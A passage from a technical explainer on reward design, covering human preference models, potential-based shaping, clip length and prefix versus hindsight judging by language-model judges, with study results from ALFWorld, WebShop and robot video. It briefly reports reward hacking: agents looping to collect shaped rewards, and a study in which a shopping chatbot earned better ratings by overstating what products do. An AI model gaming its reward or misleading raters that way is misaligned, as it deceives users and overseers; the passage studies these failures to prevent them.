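Far-sighted agents also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started the agents that had learned to reach the water reliably from each of ten cells off the usual route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 still found a way to the water, but none of the agents with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze, so the first comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the discount factor.

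The remedy depended on planning across the whole maze. The program recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone instead used a planner that concentrated on nearby states, the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, up from 93. They suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, so the agent stayed near them. They recommended a discount factor near 0 for practical use at the time and left far-sighted learning from human reward to further research.

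### What a choice between clips means

Much of that later research replaced key presses with comparisons between clips, which raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. The rater says only which clip is better. To learn from the answer, a program needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how the rater chose. The usual one gives each clip $\sigma$ a score $x(\sigma)$ and sets the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 at

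$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x(\sigma_1) - x(\sigma_2))}}$$

Under the *partial-return* model, which Christiano and colleagues used, the score is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$x(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the agent departs from the best available actions. Their *regret* model uses

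$$x(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

where the stars mean that the agent acts optimally afterwards. If nothing is random and there is no discounting, the regret of a whole clip is the value of its first state minus the rewards collected and the value of its last state.

To compare the models in the corridor example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. One clip shows the agent walking three steps left to the key, and the other shows it walking two steps right and pushing once at the locked door.

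| | Clip ending at the key | Clip ending at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the first state | −9 | −9 |
| Value of the last state | −6 | −11 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split between the clips, while the regret model predicts that people will choose the key 99.3% of the time. With this reward, regret is the number of wasted steps, the $w$ used earlier to tell a setback from a mistake.

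The regret model assumes that the rater can recognize good decisions. Someone who doesn't know that the door is locked will probably choose the wrong clip, and a program that uses the regret model will count that choice as evidence that walking to the door is a good decision.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game. The player drove a van around a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 points for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by smaller amounts. Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

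The regret model fitted better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It typically gave about a 57% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for partial return. The improvement is modest, and much of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. The more telling evidence comes from pairs whose rewards differed by the same amount, where people still tended to favor the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. Raters who know a task can give credit for what a clip makes possible later, even when the clip doesn't show it.

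The choice of model also affected what an agent learned from the data. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there were many comparisons, but the regret model did so more often when there were few. The researchers had collected some of the clip pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the partial-return model produced driving worse than random moves.

Partial return has another weakness in tasks that end at a goal. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the predicted choices, but it can reverse the best policy. If the reward for each step in the corridor is −1, the agent should finish as soon as possible, but if it is +1, the agent should never finish. Comparisons between equally long clips can't distinguish these two reward functions. Knox and colleagues suggest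 that this may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret but the program models their choices by partial return, it fits a sum of rewards to choices that came from a sum of advantages. The reward function it learns is then an estimate of the optimal advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

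If the estimate is exact, the confusion does little harm. Optimal advantages are never above 0, so for any discount factor the highest possible total is 0, and only an optimal policy achieves it. In simulations, agents even learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, because each score already contained the information needed to choose well.

Errors in the estimated advantages can bring back the positive loop. In the corridor with a penalty of 1 per step, the advantage of a step is minus the number of steps it wastes. Going left and then right from the start scores 0 and −2. Suppose the program learns advantages that are all 1.5 too high, an error that comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal. The same loop now scores +1.5 and −0.5, a gain of 1 per round trip, and an undiscounted learner that adds up the scores will never finish. Any constant above 1 has this effect.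 A learner that takes the highest-scoring action at each step is unaffected, because the constant changes every action's score equally.

Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using learned advantages in 1,080 simulated runs, and performance differed in only 75. Their rule correctly predicted which way did better in 73 of those, based on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the right behavior was to finish the task. The damage is therefore uncommon in small grids, but it can be severe.

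They reduced the problem by including clips that continued past the end of an episode, where every further step is worth 0. These clips give the learned scores a fixed but imperfect reference point. Their preferred solution, if the scores really are advantages, is to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

The same reasoning helps explain the training of early chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers used human comparisons to learn a score for whole replies, then trained the model to maximize the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but maximizing it one reply at a time is correct if the score is an advantage. That justification no longer applies when developers reuse such a score for an agent that takes many actions and add it up over the task.

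### Teaching raters which question to answer

Instead of finding a model that fits the raters, a designer can try to make the raters fit the model. In 2026 Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reported several experiments of this kind, again with the delivery game. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret but were not told to use it. Each display shifted people's choices toward the corresponding model, and the agents learned better reward functions from those choices at most sample sizes. This was only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate the true regret would not need to ask people.

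A more practical experiment taught participants to work out one of the two quantities themselves. Each group had ten people, who compared 50 pairs of clips. Training again moved their choices toward the intended model. Agents learned better from people trained to use regret than from untrained people, but training people to use partial return gave comparatively poor results. Regret is also the more useful target for judging detours, because a rater who followed partial return exactly would be indifferent between the two corridor clips above.

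The training for regret didn't carry over to a new game with a spaceship. Participants trained in partial return still followed it there, but those trained in regret matched the regret model no better than untrained participants. The researchers suspect fatigue, since working out regret takes more effort and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room to improve, because untrained participants already fitted the regret model better than trained participants fitted the partial return model. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not in others.

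### Progress scores that cancel out

Scores for apparent progress need not be right about individual steps if the learner adds them up and the errors cancel. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the condition for this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, published in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add to the reward for each step

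$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Conversely, for any added reward that is based on single steps but doesn't have this form, there is some task in which none of the originally optimal policies stays optimal.

The proof of the first part takes two lines. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the additions have a discounted total of

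$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. In an endless episode, discounting shrinks the last term to 0 as long as the potential is bounded. The agent can't change its starting state, so the additions change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank.

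The distance judge fits this form when there is no discounting. Its potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The nine-step plan scores −1 three times and +1 six times, totaling +3. A plan that goes to the door before fetching the key also totals +3. The detour therefore does not lower the total score, and an agent that stays at the door gets only +2.

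With a discount factor of 0.9, the plain distance scores no longer cancel, which is why staying at the door came out ahead earlier. Building the discount into the scores fixes this. The table includes the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

| Scores added to the reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | First step left | First step right | Return for fetching the key and finishing | Return for staying at the door |
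|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reduction in distance | −1 | +1 | 1.14 | 1.90 |
| Potential-based version | −0.6 | +1.2 | 3.43 | 3.00 |

The gap in the last row is 0.43, exactly what the original reward gave for finishing in nine steps. But the first step left still scores worse than the first step right. An agent that looks only one step ahead will walk to the door under either version, because the theorem is about the total, which this agent never computes. Even a far-sighted agent may need many attempts to get past the three discouraging steps.

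A better potential removes this difficulty too. Ng and colleagues singled out the optimal value function as a particularly good choice. If $\Phi = V^*$ and nothing is random, the reward plus the addition becomes

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

As Knox and colleagues point out, this is the optimal advantage, which sends even the shortsighted agent to the key. A designer rarely knows the optimal values, but a potential that accounts for the trip to the key helps more than one based on distance alone.

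### Changes that break the guarantee

The cancellation depends on the agent losing points when it moves away from the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm discovered this while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. The corridor has the same problem if steps left score 0 instead of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping right and left forever returns 5.26, while fetching the key and finishing returns 3.85. Removing negative scores to avoid penalizing necessary detours therefore gives the agent a new incentive not to finish.

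The process reward models described earlier can cause this even if no one deliberately removes negative scores. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the raw scores are added up as the agent's reward, no step can lower the total and longer attempts tend to earn more. If the score estimates the chance of success, it is a value, and a designer who needs a reward should use the discounted change in the score from one step to the next, with the potential set to 0 at the end.

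Changes in the progress predictions of Robometer, a reward model from 2026, cancel over an episode as the theorem requires, provided the designer handles the discount and the end of the episode correctly. Other reward models from that year compare the scene before and after a movement, and their scores may not cancel. One might give +0.6 for moving a cup toward a shelf and −0.4 for moving it back, so each round trip would gain 0.2. TRCA's rubric scores carry a similar risk if an agent can earn credit for the same action repeatedly. To check for this, a designer can collect sequences of steps that return to the same state and add up the judge's scores for each one. If any total is positive, summing the scores as a reward is unsafe.

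Penalizing the agent for returning to a place it has already visited can deter necessary detours as well as loops. In the corridor, the shortest plan passes through cells 1, 2 and 3 twice. Suppose the only other reward is 1 at the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and standing still doesn't count as a return. A penalty of 0.25 per return makes the successful plan worth −0.06, so the agent does better by standing still. Any penalty above about 0.22 has this effect. The program can avoid this by counting the key as part of the state, so that going back through a cell with the key isn't a return. For a software agent, opening the same file again after a test has failed may likewise be a new state.

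A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents endless repetition, but it can still change the best route. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives 0.5 the first time it reaches the door, in addition to 1 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the nine-step plan is worth 0.67. Visiting the door first, then fetching the key and returning, takes 13 steps but is worth 0.73, so the agent wastes four steps to collect the bonus early. Bonuses for real prerequisites avoid this mistake, but they must also be designed carefully.

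Stopping episodes early can bias training even when the potential is correct. Suppose training uses undiscounted distance scores and cuts every attempt off after five steps. An agent that fetches the key has got back to cell 2 with a total of −1, while an agent that walks to the door has +2. The proof required a potential of 0 at the end of the episode, but the agents' potentials at the cut-off are −4 and −1. Setting the final potential to 0 adds 4 to the first total and 1 to the second, making both +3. This removes the bias toward the door but gives the agent no reason to prefer the key, because no attempt lasts long enough to reach the goal. The designer then has to allow longer attempts or estimate the value of the state where each one stopped.

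## Choosing what the judge sees and what it is asked

A designer who knows how the learner will use a score must still decide how much of the episode to show the judge and what to ask about it.

### How long a clip has to be

Showing the judge a longer clip can help it see past a detour, but even in the corridor the clip has to be very long. Suppose a judge compares the agent's distance to the goal at the start and end of a clip that begins when the agent sets off. In one clip, the agent follows the shortest plan, going to the key and back. In the other, it walks to the door and stands there. The table shows how much closer the agent is to the goal at the end of each clip.

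| Steps in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the key | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Standing at the door | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

As before, the trip to the key shows a gain from seven steps on. But a judge choosing between the two clips prefers the door at up to seven steps, has no preference at eight, and prefers the key only at nine, which is the whole plan. Making a very short clip slightly longer doesn't help, because the loss keeps growing until the agent turns around at the key.

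More generally, let the key be $m$ steps behind the agent and the goal $d$ steps ahead, with the door just before the goal. The whole plan then takes $2m+d$ steps. An agent that fetches the key is closer to the goal than where it started after $2m+1$ steps, as close as an agent waiting at the door after $2m+d-1$, and closer than that agent after $2m+d$. With the key 20 steps behind and the goal 3 steps ahead, these thresholds are 41, 42 and 43 steps. If the door is farther from the goal, fetching the key pulls ahead slightly sooner, because the agent without the key can't get as close. With the door between cells 4 and 5 of the corridor, this happens at eight steps instead of nine.

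Starting the clip later also helps, because any clip that begins at the key and follows the plan shows progress, even if it lasts only one step. But a designer can pick that starting point only if they already know that the key matters.

A longer window also gives the whole clip one score instead of scoring each step. In an 11-step window, an agent that follows the shortest plan and stops at the goal scores +3. An agent that steps right and then left before following the same plan also scores +3. Its two wasted steps get the same credit as the nine useful ones, just as they would from a single reward at the end of the task.

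A judge who can estimate what will happen after the clip needs to see less. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyze a judge who adds up the rewards inside a clip and then guesses how well the current agent will do from the last step on. The guess may be wrong by up to $\nu$. If each clip has $L$ steps, the judge watches $N$ steps in total and every reward lies between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of the agent's policy is at most

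$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The first term comes from error in the judge's guess about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, one-step clips leave all of that error, while nine-step clips leave 43% of it. The square-root term grows with clip length because the judge sees fewer clips for the same amount of watching. For example, if $\nu$ is 5, half the largest possible return, and the bound holds with 95% probability, the best clip length is 21 steps when the judge can watch 1,000 steps in total and 34 when it can watch 10,000.

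Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated running robot, where the best clip length rose with the number of steps the judge could watch. Their simulated judge scored the end of each clip by the rewards the agent later collected, so it was never short-sighted. For a judge who doesn't know what a key is for, $\nu$ is large, and only long clips reduce its effect.

The form of the judge's answer also affects how much it helps to divide a task into segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analyzes episodes of $H$ steps divided into $k$ segments. Using more segments speeds up learning greatly if the judge gives only a yes or no for each one, but hardly at all if the judge reports each segment's total reward. The paper's bounds for yes-or-no feedback depend on $e^{Hr_{\max}/2k}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step.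 For a nine-step episode with rewards of at most 1, that factor falls from about 90 with one segment to 4.5 with three. However, the analysis assumes that the answers reflect the true rewards in each segment, so it doesn't justify showing short clips to a judge who mistakes a detour for a step backward.

Simulations are also inconclusive. When Knox and colleagues varied clip length from 1 to 20 steps, the benefit of longer clips ranged from large to none.

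### An easy subgoal that gets in the way

A designer can avoid this trade-off by showing the judge a long stretch of the episode but asking about a single step. In *prefix judging*, the judge sees the episode only up to that step. In *hindsight judging*, it sees the whole episode. (Even a prefix judge may need more than the latest moment, since a robot's current camera image may not show what it has already done.)

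*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judging, using the same models both to act and to judge. It tested *decision models*, which choose from a list of options or give a score between 0 and 1 without writing out any reasoning. Three were dedicated products: JEV from TypeSafe AI, Decider v1.2 from Perplexity and GPT Decisions from OpenAI. The other three were general language models with reasoning switched off: GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen3.8-27B with two ways of reading its answers.

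All six models worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, clean, heat, cool and move objects. JEV also scored another agent's steps in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find a product, choose options such as size and color, and buy it.

As agents, all the models struggled when one part of a task had to come before another. JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks that involved moving two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of those that required it to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. In many failures, the agent put the object down at its destination without doing this first, for example leaving a mug there that it should have heated.

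Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which one action would complete the easy part of the task while its prerequisite was still undone. JEV gave that action 63.8% of its probability and actions toward the prerequisite only 14.6%. When the researchers removed the easy part from the goal, changing "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", the share for actions toward the prerequisite rose to 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction.

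Liu and colleagues conclude that the models know the required step but are distracted by an easier one. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the shortened goal also tells the model what to do next. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of seventeen fast decision systems and a reasoning model, gives a slightly different diagnosis. It found that most wrong actions followed a correct reading of the situation, and that in open-ended tasks the models lacked the next subgoal. The shortened goal would help under either explanation.

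Hints helped much less. A reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements changed the six models' success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. An added example about heating a mug before placing it raised one Qwen version's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% and JEV's from 19.0% to 24.1%, but lowered Decider v1.2's from 89.7% to 85.3%.

The same models may do better as judges. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, also from 2026, found that JEV does well when it can assess each option from the information in front of it. In its tests, JEV chose the best reply in 98% of simple games with a payoff table once it knew the opponent's move, but solved only 31% of ALFWorld games by itself. Hindsight gives a judge a similar advantage, because the judge can read what followed from a step instead of predicting it.

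### What the rest of the episode changes

Liu and colleagues first asked the judges about actions taken from the 116 situations, using only attempts that later succeeded. JEV's average score for whether the action had helped rose from 0.41 with the prefix to 0.59 in hindsight, and the average rose for all six models. But a judge that raised every score after seeing a success would show the same pattern.

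A single episode with both useful and wasteful steps is more revealing. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug there first, then took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives JEV's scores for each step based on the prefix alone, the prefix plus the step's immediate result, or the whole episode.

| Step | Prefix | With immediate result | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
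| 1. Look around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2. Look again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3. Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 4. Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5. Go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7. Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
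| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 11. Go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12. Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When JEV judged from the prefix alone, it repeated the mistake it had made as an agent, scoring putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and going to the microwave at 0.23. Adding the immediate result widened the gap, much as a slightly longer clip makes the trip to the key look worse. Showing it the whole episode narrowed the gap to 0.60 against 0.50 and raised the score for opening the microwave from 0.20 to 0.76.

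Hindsight didn't fully correct the ranking, though. Going to the cabinet with a cold mug wastes one step, and putting the mug down there wastes two. Taking it back wastes none. Like lifting B off C in Sussman's puzzle, it is a necessary setback if progress means the number of requirements met. Even when given the whole episode, JEV scored the two wasteful steps higher, at 0.68 and 0.60, than taking the mug back, at 0.50.

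Liu and colleagues also measured how much JEV's ranking of the steps changed as it saw more. Across 2,849 steps in 167 episodes, steps moved an average of 1.95 places from their prefix ranking when JEV saw the immediate result, and 3.30 places when it saw everything. The extra context changed the judgments considerably, but these figures don't measure how often it improved them.

### Asking about success or about the step

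The same study paired each of the two views with each of two questions. The success question, which Liu and colleagues call "Value", is how likely the agent is to complete the task within its remaining steps if it takes this action and then continues as before. The contribution question, which they call "Progress", is "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" The instructions add that later failure doesn't cancel useful progress and that "later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful."

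The success question makes sense when the judge sees only the prefix, because the outcome is still open and a good answer estimates the return expected after the action. In hindsight, the judge can usually tell how the episode ended, so it gives every step nearly the same score, which just repeats the final result. In a corridor run that visits the door before fetching the key, every step gets a score near 1, including the two toward the door. In a run that stays at the door, every step gets a score near 0.

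Liu and colleagues tested this on 462 ALFWorld episodes. They hid explicit success labels from the judges but left the last observation visible. JEV's average hindsight scores were as follows.

| Type of step | Success question | Contribution question |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changes nothing and reveals nothing new | 0.577 | 0.298 |

With the success question, steps that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than steps in the same episode that changed nothing. The gap grew to 0.36 with the contribution question, and all six models separated the two groups better with it. They still made many errors. For an episode with n completed subgoals, the researchers took the n steps that Decider v1.2 scored highest. Across episodes, this selection missed 36.5% of the steps that had completed a subgoal.

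This comparison is also easier than judging a detour. Going to the microwave completes no subgoal, so it belongs in the "other" row, which mixes sensible preparation with aimless walking. The mug episode is better evidence about detours, but it is only one episode.

### Using the scores in training

Liu and colleagues then used JEV to help train a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each task, the small model made eight attempts. After they ended, JEV scored every step, and the researchers added its scores to the advantages that GRPO calculates from the outcomes:

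$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}_{i,t}$ is the outcome-based advantage for step $t$ of attempt $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is JEV's score, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all steps in the eight attempts. Steps that score above average become more likely, and those below average less likely. If all the returns in a group are identical, the outcome part is zero and the advantage depends only on JEV's scores.

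The method treats each score as an advantage and doesn't sum the scores over an episode, which removes the incentive to repeat steps just to collect more high scores. The scores are not exact advantages, however, because $\bar{s}$ pools scores from all the states the group visited.

If we use the mug episode's own average score for $\bar{s}$, prefix judging would add 0.14 to the advantage of putting the cold mug away and subtract 0.14 from that of going to the microwave. Hindsight judging would subtract 0.01 for putting the mug away and 0.06 for going to the microwave, and add 0.07 for opening the microwave. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for the mistake but still slightly discourages the necessary trip to the microwave. When half the attempts in a group succeed, the outcome part of the advantage is roughly +1 or −1, so JEV's scores adjust the outcome signal without overriding it.

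The next table shows success rates for the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models. The middle columns combine the rates that Liu and colleagues report for each type of ALFWorld task. "Ordered" tasks are those that require cleaning, heating or cooling first.

| Training signal | ALFWorld, all | Unordered tasks | Ordered tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 72.8% | – | – | 56.8% |
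| Prefix, success question | 79.0% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, contribution question | 78.3% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, success question | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, contribution question | 82.9% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 71.4% |

Hindsight with the contribution question did best overall in both environments, and its lead was largest on ordered tasks, where necessary detours are most likely. It also produced faster agents, which completed 50.7% of WebShop tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% for hindsight with the success question. A poor agent can still be a useful judge. JEV could complete only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks itself, but the small model trained on its judgments completed 82.9%.

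On unordered tasks, the prefix judge with the success question did slightly better than the overall winner. Hindsight may not help designers whose tasks contain no necessary setbacks.

On WebShop, even hindsight with the success question beat outcome-only training by 11.5 points, although its scores should mostly repeat the outcome. Some of the gain may therefore not come from better judgments about individual steps. Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that training, so differences in setup could have contributed.

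With the best combination, the larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, gains of 6.2 and 7.5 points over outcome-only training. Scoring cost only $22 to $30 per training run. But the researchers trained with only one judge, JEV, both environments are text-only, and no episode lasted more than 30 actions. Each reported average covers three evaluations of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Small differences, such as 79.0% against 78.3%, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

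### When hindsight misleads

Knowing how an episode ended can make a lucky guess look like a good decision. If the delivery robot at the fork guesses the address and happens to be right, it delivers the parcel in four steps, for a return of 0.729. If it reads the notice first, the return is 0.478. A judge comparing these two finished episodes would prefer the guess, although guessing returns only 0.365 on average. To evaluate the decision fairly, the judge has to consider what the robot knew at the fork.

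Under a labeling rubric in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), the labeler sees the complete episode but has to consider what the agent knew before acting and whether the action was reasonable at that point. The labeler can't call a step critical merely because success followed, or useless merely because the episode failed. Each label depends on what happened later, but the written reasoning that accompanies it may use only the episode up to that step.

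Hindsight also helps the judge less when an agent leaves a useful detour unfinished. If the agent in the corridor fetches the key and then runs out of time, nothing in the episode shows what the key was for. Instructing the judge that later failure doesn't cancel useful progress helps only if the judge can work out the key's purpose by itself. Hindsight is also unavailable while an agent is still acting.

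Seeing the outcome can change people's judgments considerably. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to choose products with the help of a shopping chatbot that could see product details they couldn't. One version of the chatbot had learned from ratings that a language model gave straight after a conversation, and another from ratings it gave after a simulated outcome. Participants rated their conversation before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

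| Chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Share regretting the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely reflected the difference. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can influence a rater who has to predict the outcome, earning a better score by overstating what a product does. An agent trained on prefix judgments could similarly learn to make a useless step sound promising. Raters in the study judged whole conversations, though, so the results don't show how well people judge individual steps in hindsight.

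Hindsight prompts are already used to judge single steps. *DENSE* (2026) gives a language model the complete episode and asks it to label every action in one pass, so that the model can mark down actions that later events undid or made redundant. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead builds hindsight into the training algorithm.

### How the wording directs attention

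A judge that sees all the relevant information can still overlook it if it is asked about something else. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this by inserting errors into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Many of the errors, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi varied what the judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, saw and what it had to check. The table shows how much more often the judge flagged runs with these hidden errors than the same runs without them, where 0 means it could not tell them apart and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

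| What the judge saw | Asked about the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

A judge that sees only the reply can't detect an error that leaves the reply unchanged, whatever question it is asked. Showing the judge every step wasn't enough either when the question was about the reply. It caught all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. These results come from one model and one simulated help desk, and the errors are simpler than many that agents make on their own.

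People respond to wording too, though less strongly. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked three groups of nine people different questions about pairs of clips: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices toward the partial-return model, which is the wrong direction if raters are meant to credit detours. The effect was small but statistically significant. The question about decision-making moved choices toward the regret model, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance.

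The researchers repeated the experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices significantly toward the regret model, although the researchers had written it to make people consider where the van ended up, luck included. Only ten people answered each question, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a designer can't predict the effect of a wording without testing it on the people who will judge.

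## Scoring progress from robot video

Models that estimate a robot's progress from camera images often score it from 0 to 100. People would struggle to say whether a half-lifted cup is 30% or 40% of the way to its shelf, so developers usually train these models on labels that are easier to get than a human score for every frame. How the model scores a step that undoes earlier work depends largely on where those labels come from.

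### Where the labels come from

The cheapest label is elapsed time. In a successful demonstration that starts at $t_0$ and finishes at $t_S$, the frame at time $t$ gets the label

$$y_t = \frac{t - t_0}{t_S - t_0}$$

On the shortest plan in the corridor, each of the nine steps raises this label by 1/9, including the three that lead away from the goal. Time labels therefore rise during a necessary setback, but they also rise during every other step, whether or not it is needed. If the demonstrator walks to the door before going for the key, the run takes 13 steps, and each of the four unnecessary steps raises the label as much as any other.

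A model can also fail to credit the detour if the camera doesn't show enough. Suppose a model learns from demonstrations of the shortest plan, but the video shows only the floor and not whether the agent has the key. The agent is in cell 3 at the start, with a label of 0, and again after six steps, with a label of 6/9. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 3/9, both times.

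| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 3/9 | 2/9, 4/9 | 1/9, 5/9 | 0, 6/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Best estimate from one image | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1 |

This model's estimate doesn't rise as the agent walks to the key, but it jumps by 4/9 when the agent takes its first step toward the locked door. Although the labels scored the detour correctly, the model ended up scoring progress much like the distance judge.

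Successful demonstrations also contain few examples of things going wrong. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two earlier models, ReWiND and SARM, make up for this with parts of demonstrations played backward and labeled as falling progress. A reversed clip of a robot putting a mug in a cabinet shows the robot taking it out. The falling label is right if the mug belongs in the cabinet, but wrong if the robot still has to take it out and heat it. The corridor has the same problem. Played backward, the first three steps show the agent moving from cell 0 to cell 3 with falling labels. The next three steps, played forward, look the same through the floor camera but have rising labels.

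Generative Value Learning gives a general-purpose model the frames of a video in random order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. The shuffling prevents the model from simply raising its estimate with every frame. But the usual check compares these estimates with the original frame order, which still relies on the assumption that later frames show more progress. Wang and colleagues point out that this check can penalize a model for correctly reporting a drop in progress.

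Stage labels require more work because annotators have to divide the task into named stages and give each stage a share of the total. If they list fetching the key and reaching the goal as equal stages of the corridor task, the detour to the key counts as progress. The three steps to the key add 1/6 each, and the other six steps add 1/12 each.

Stage labels also need a rule for progress within a stage. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, divide each stage's credit according to how much the image changes from one frame to the next:

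$$p(t) = \frac{\sum_{\tau \le t} w(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \le T} w(\tau)\, r(\tau)}$$

Here $T$ is the end of the episode, $r(\tau)$ is the frame's share of the visual change in its stage, and $w(\tau)$ is a weight based on the length of the stage. Neither factor can be negative, so this label can never fall. A robot that drops an object mid-stage earns credit because the drop changes the image.

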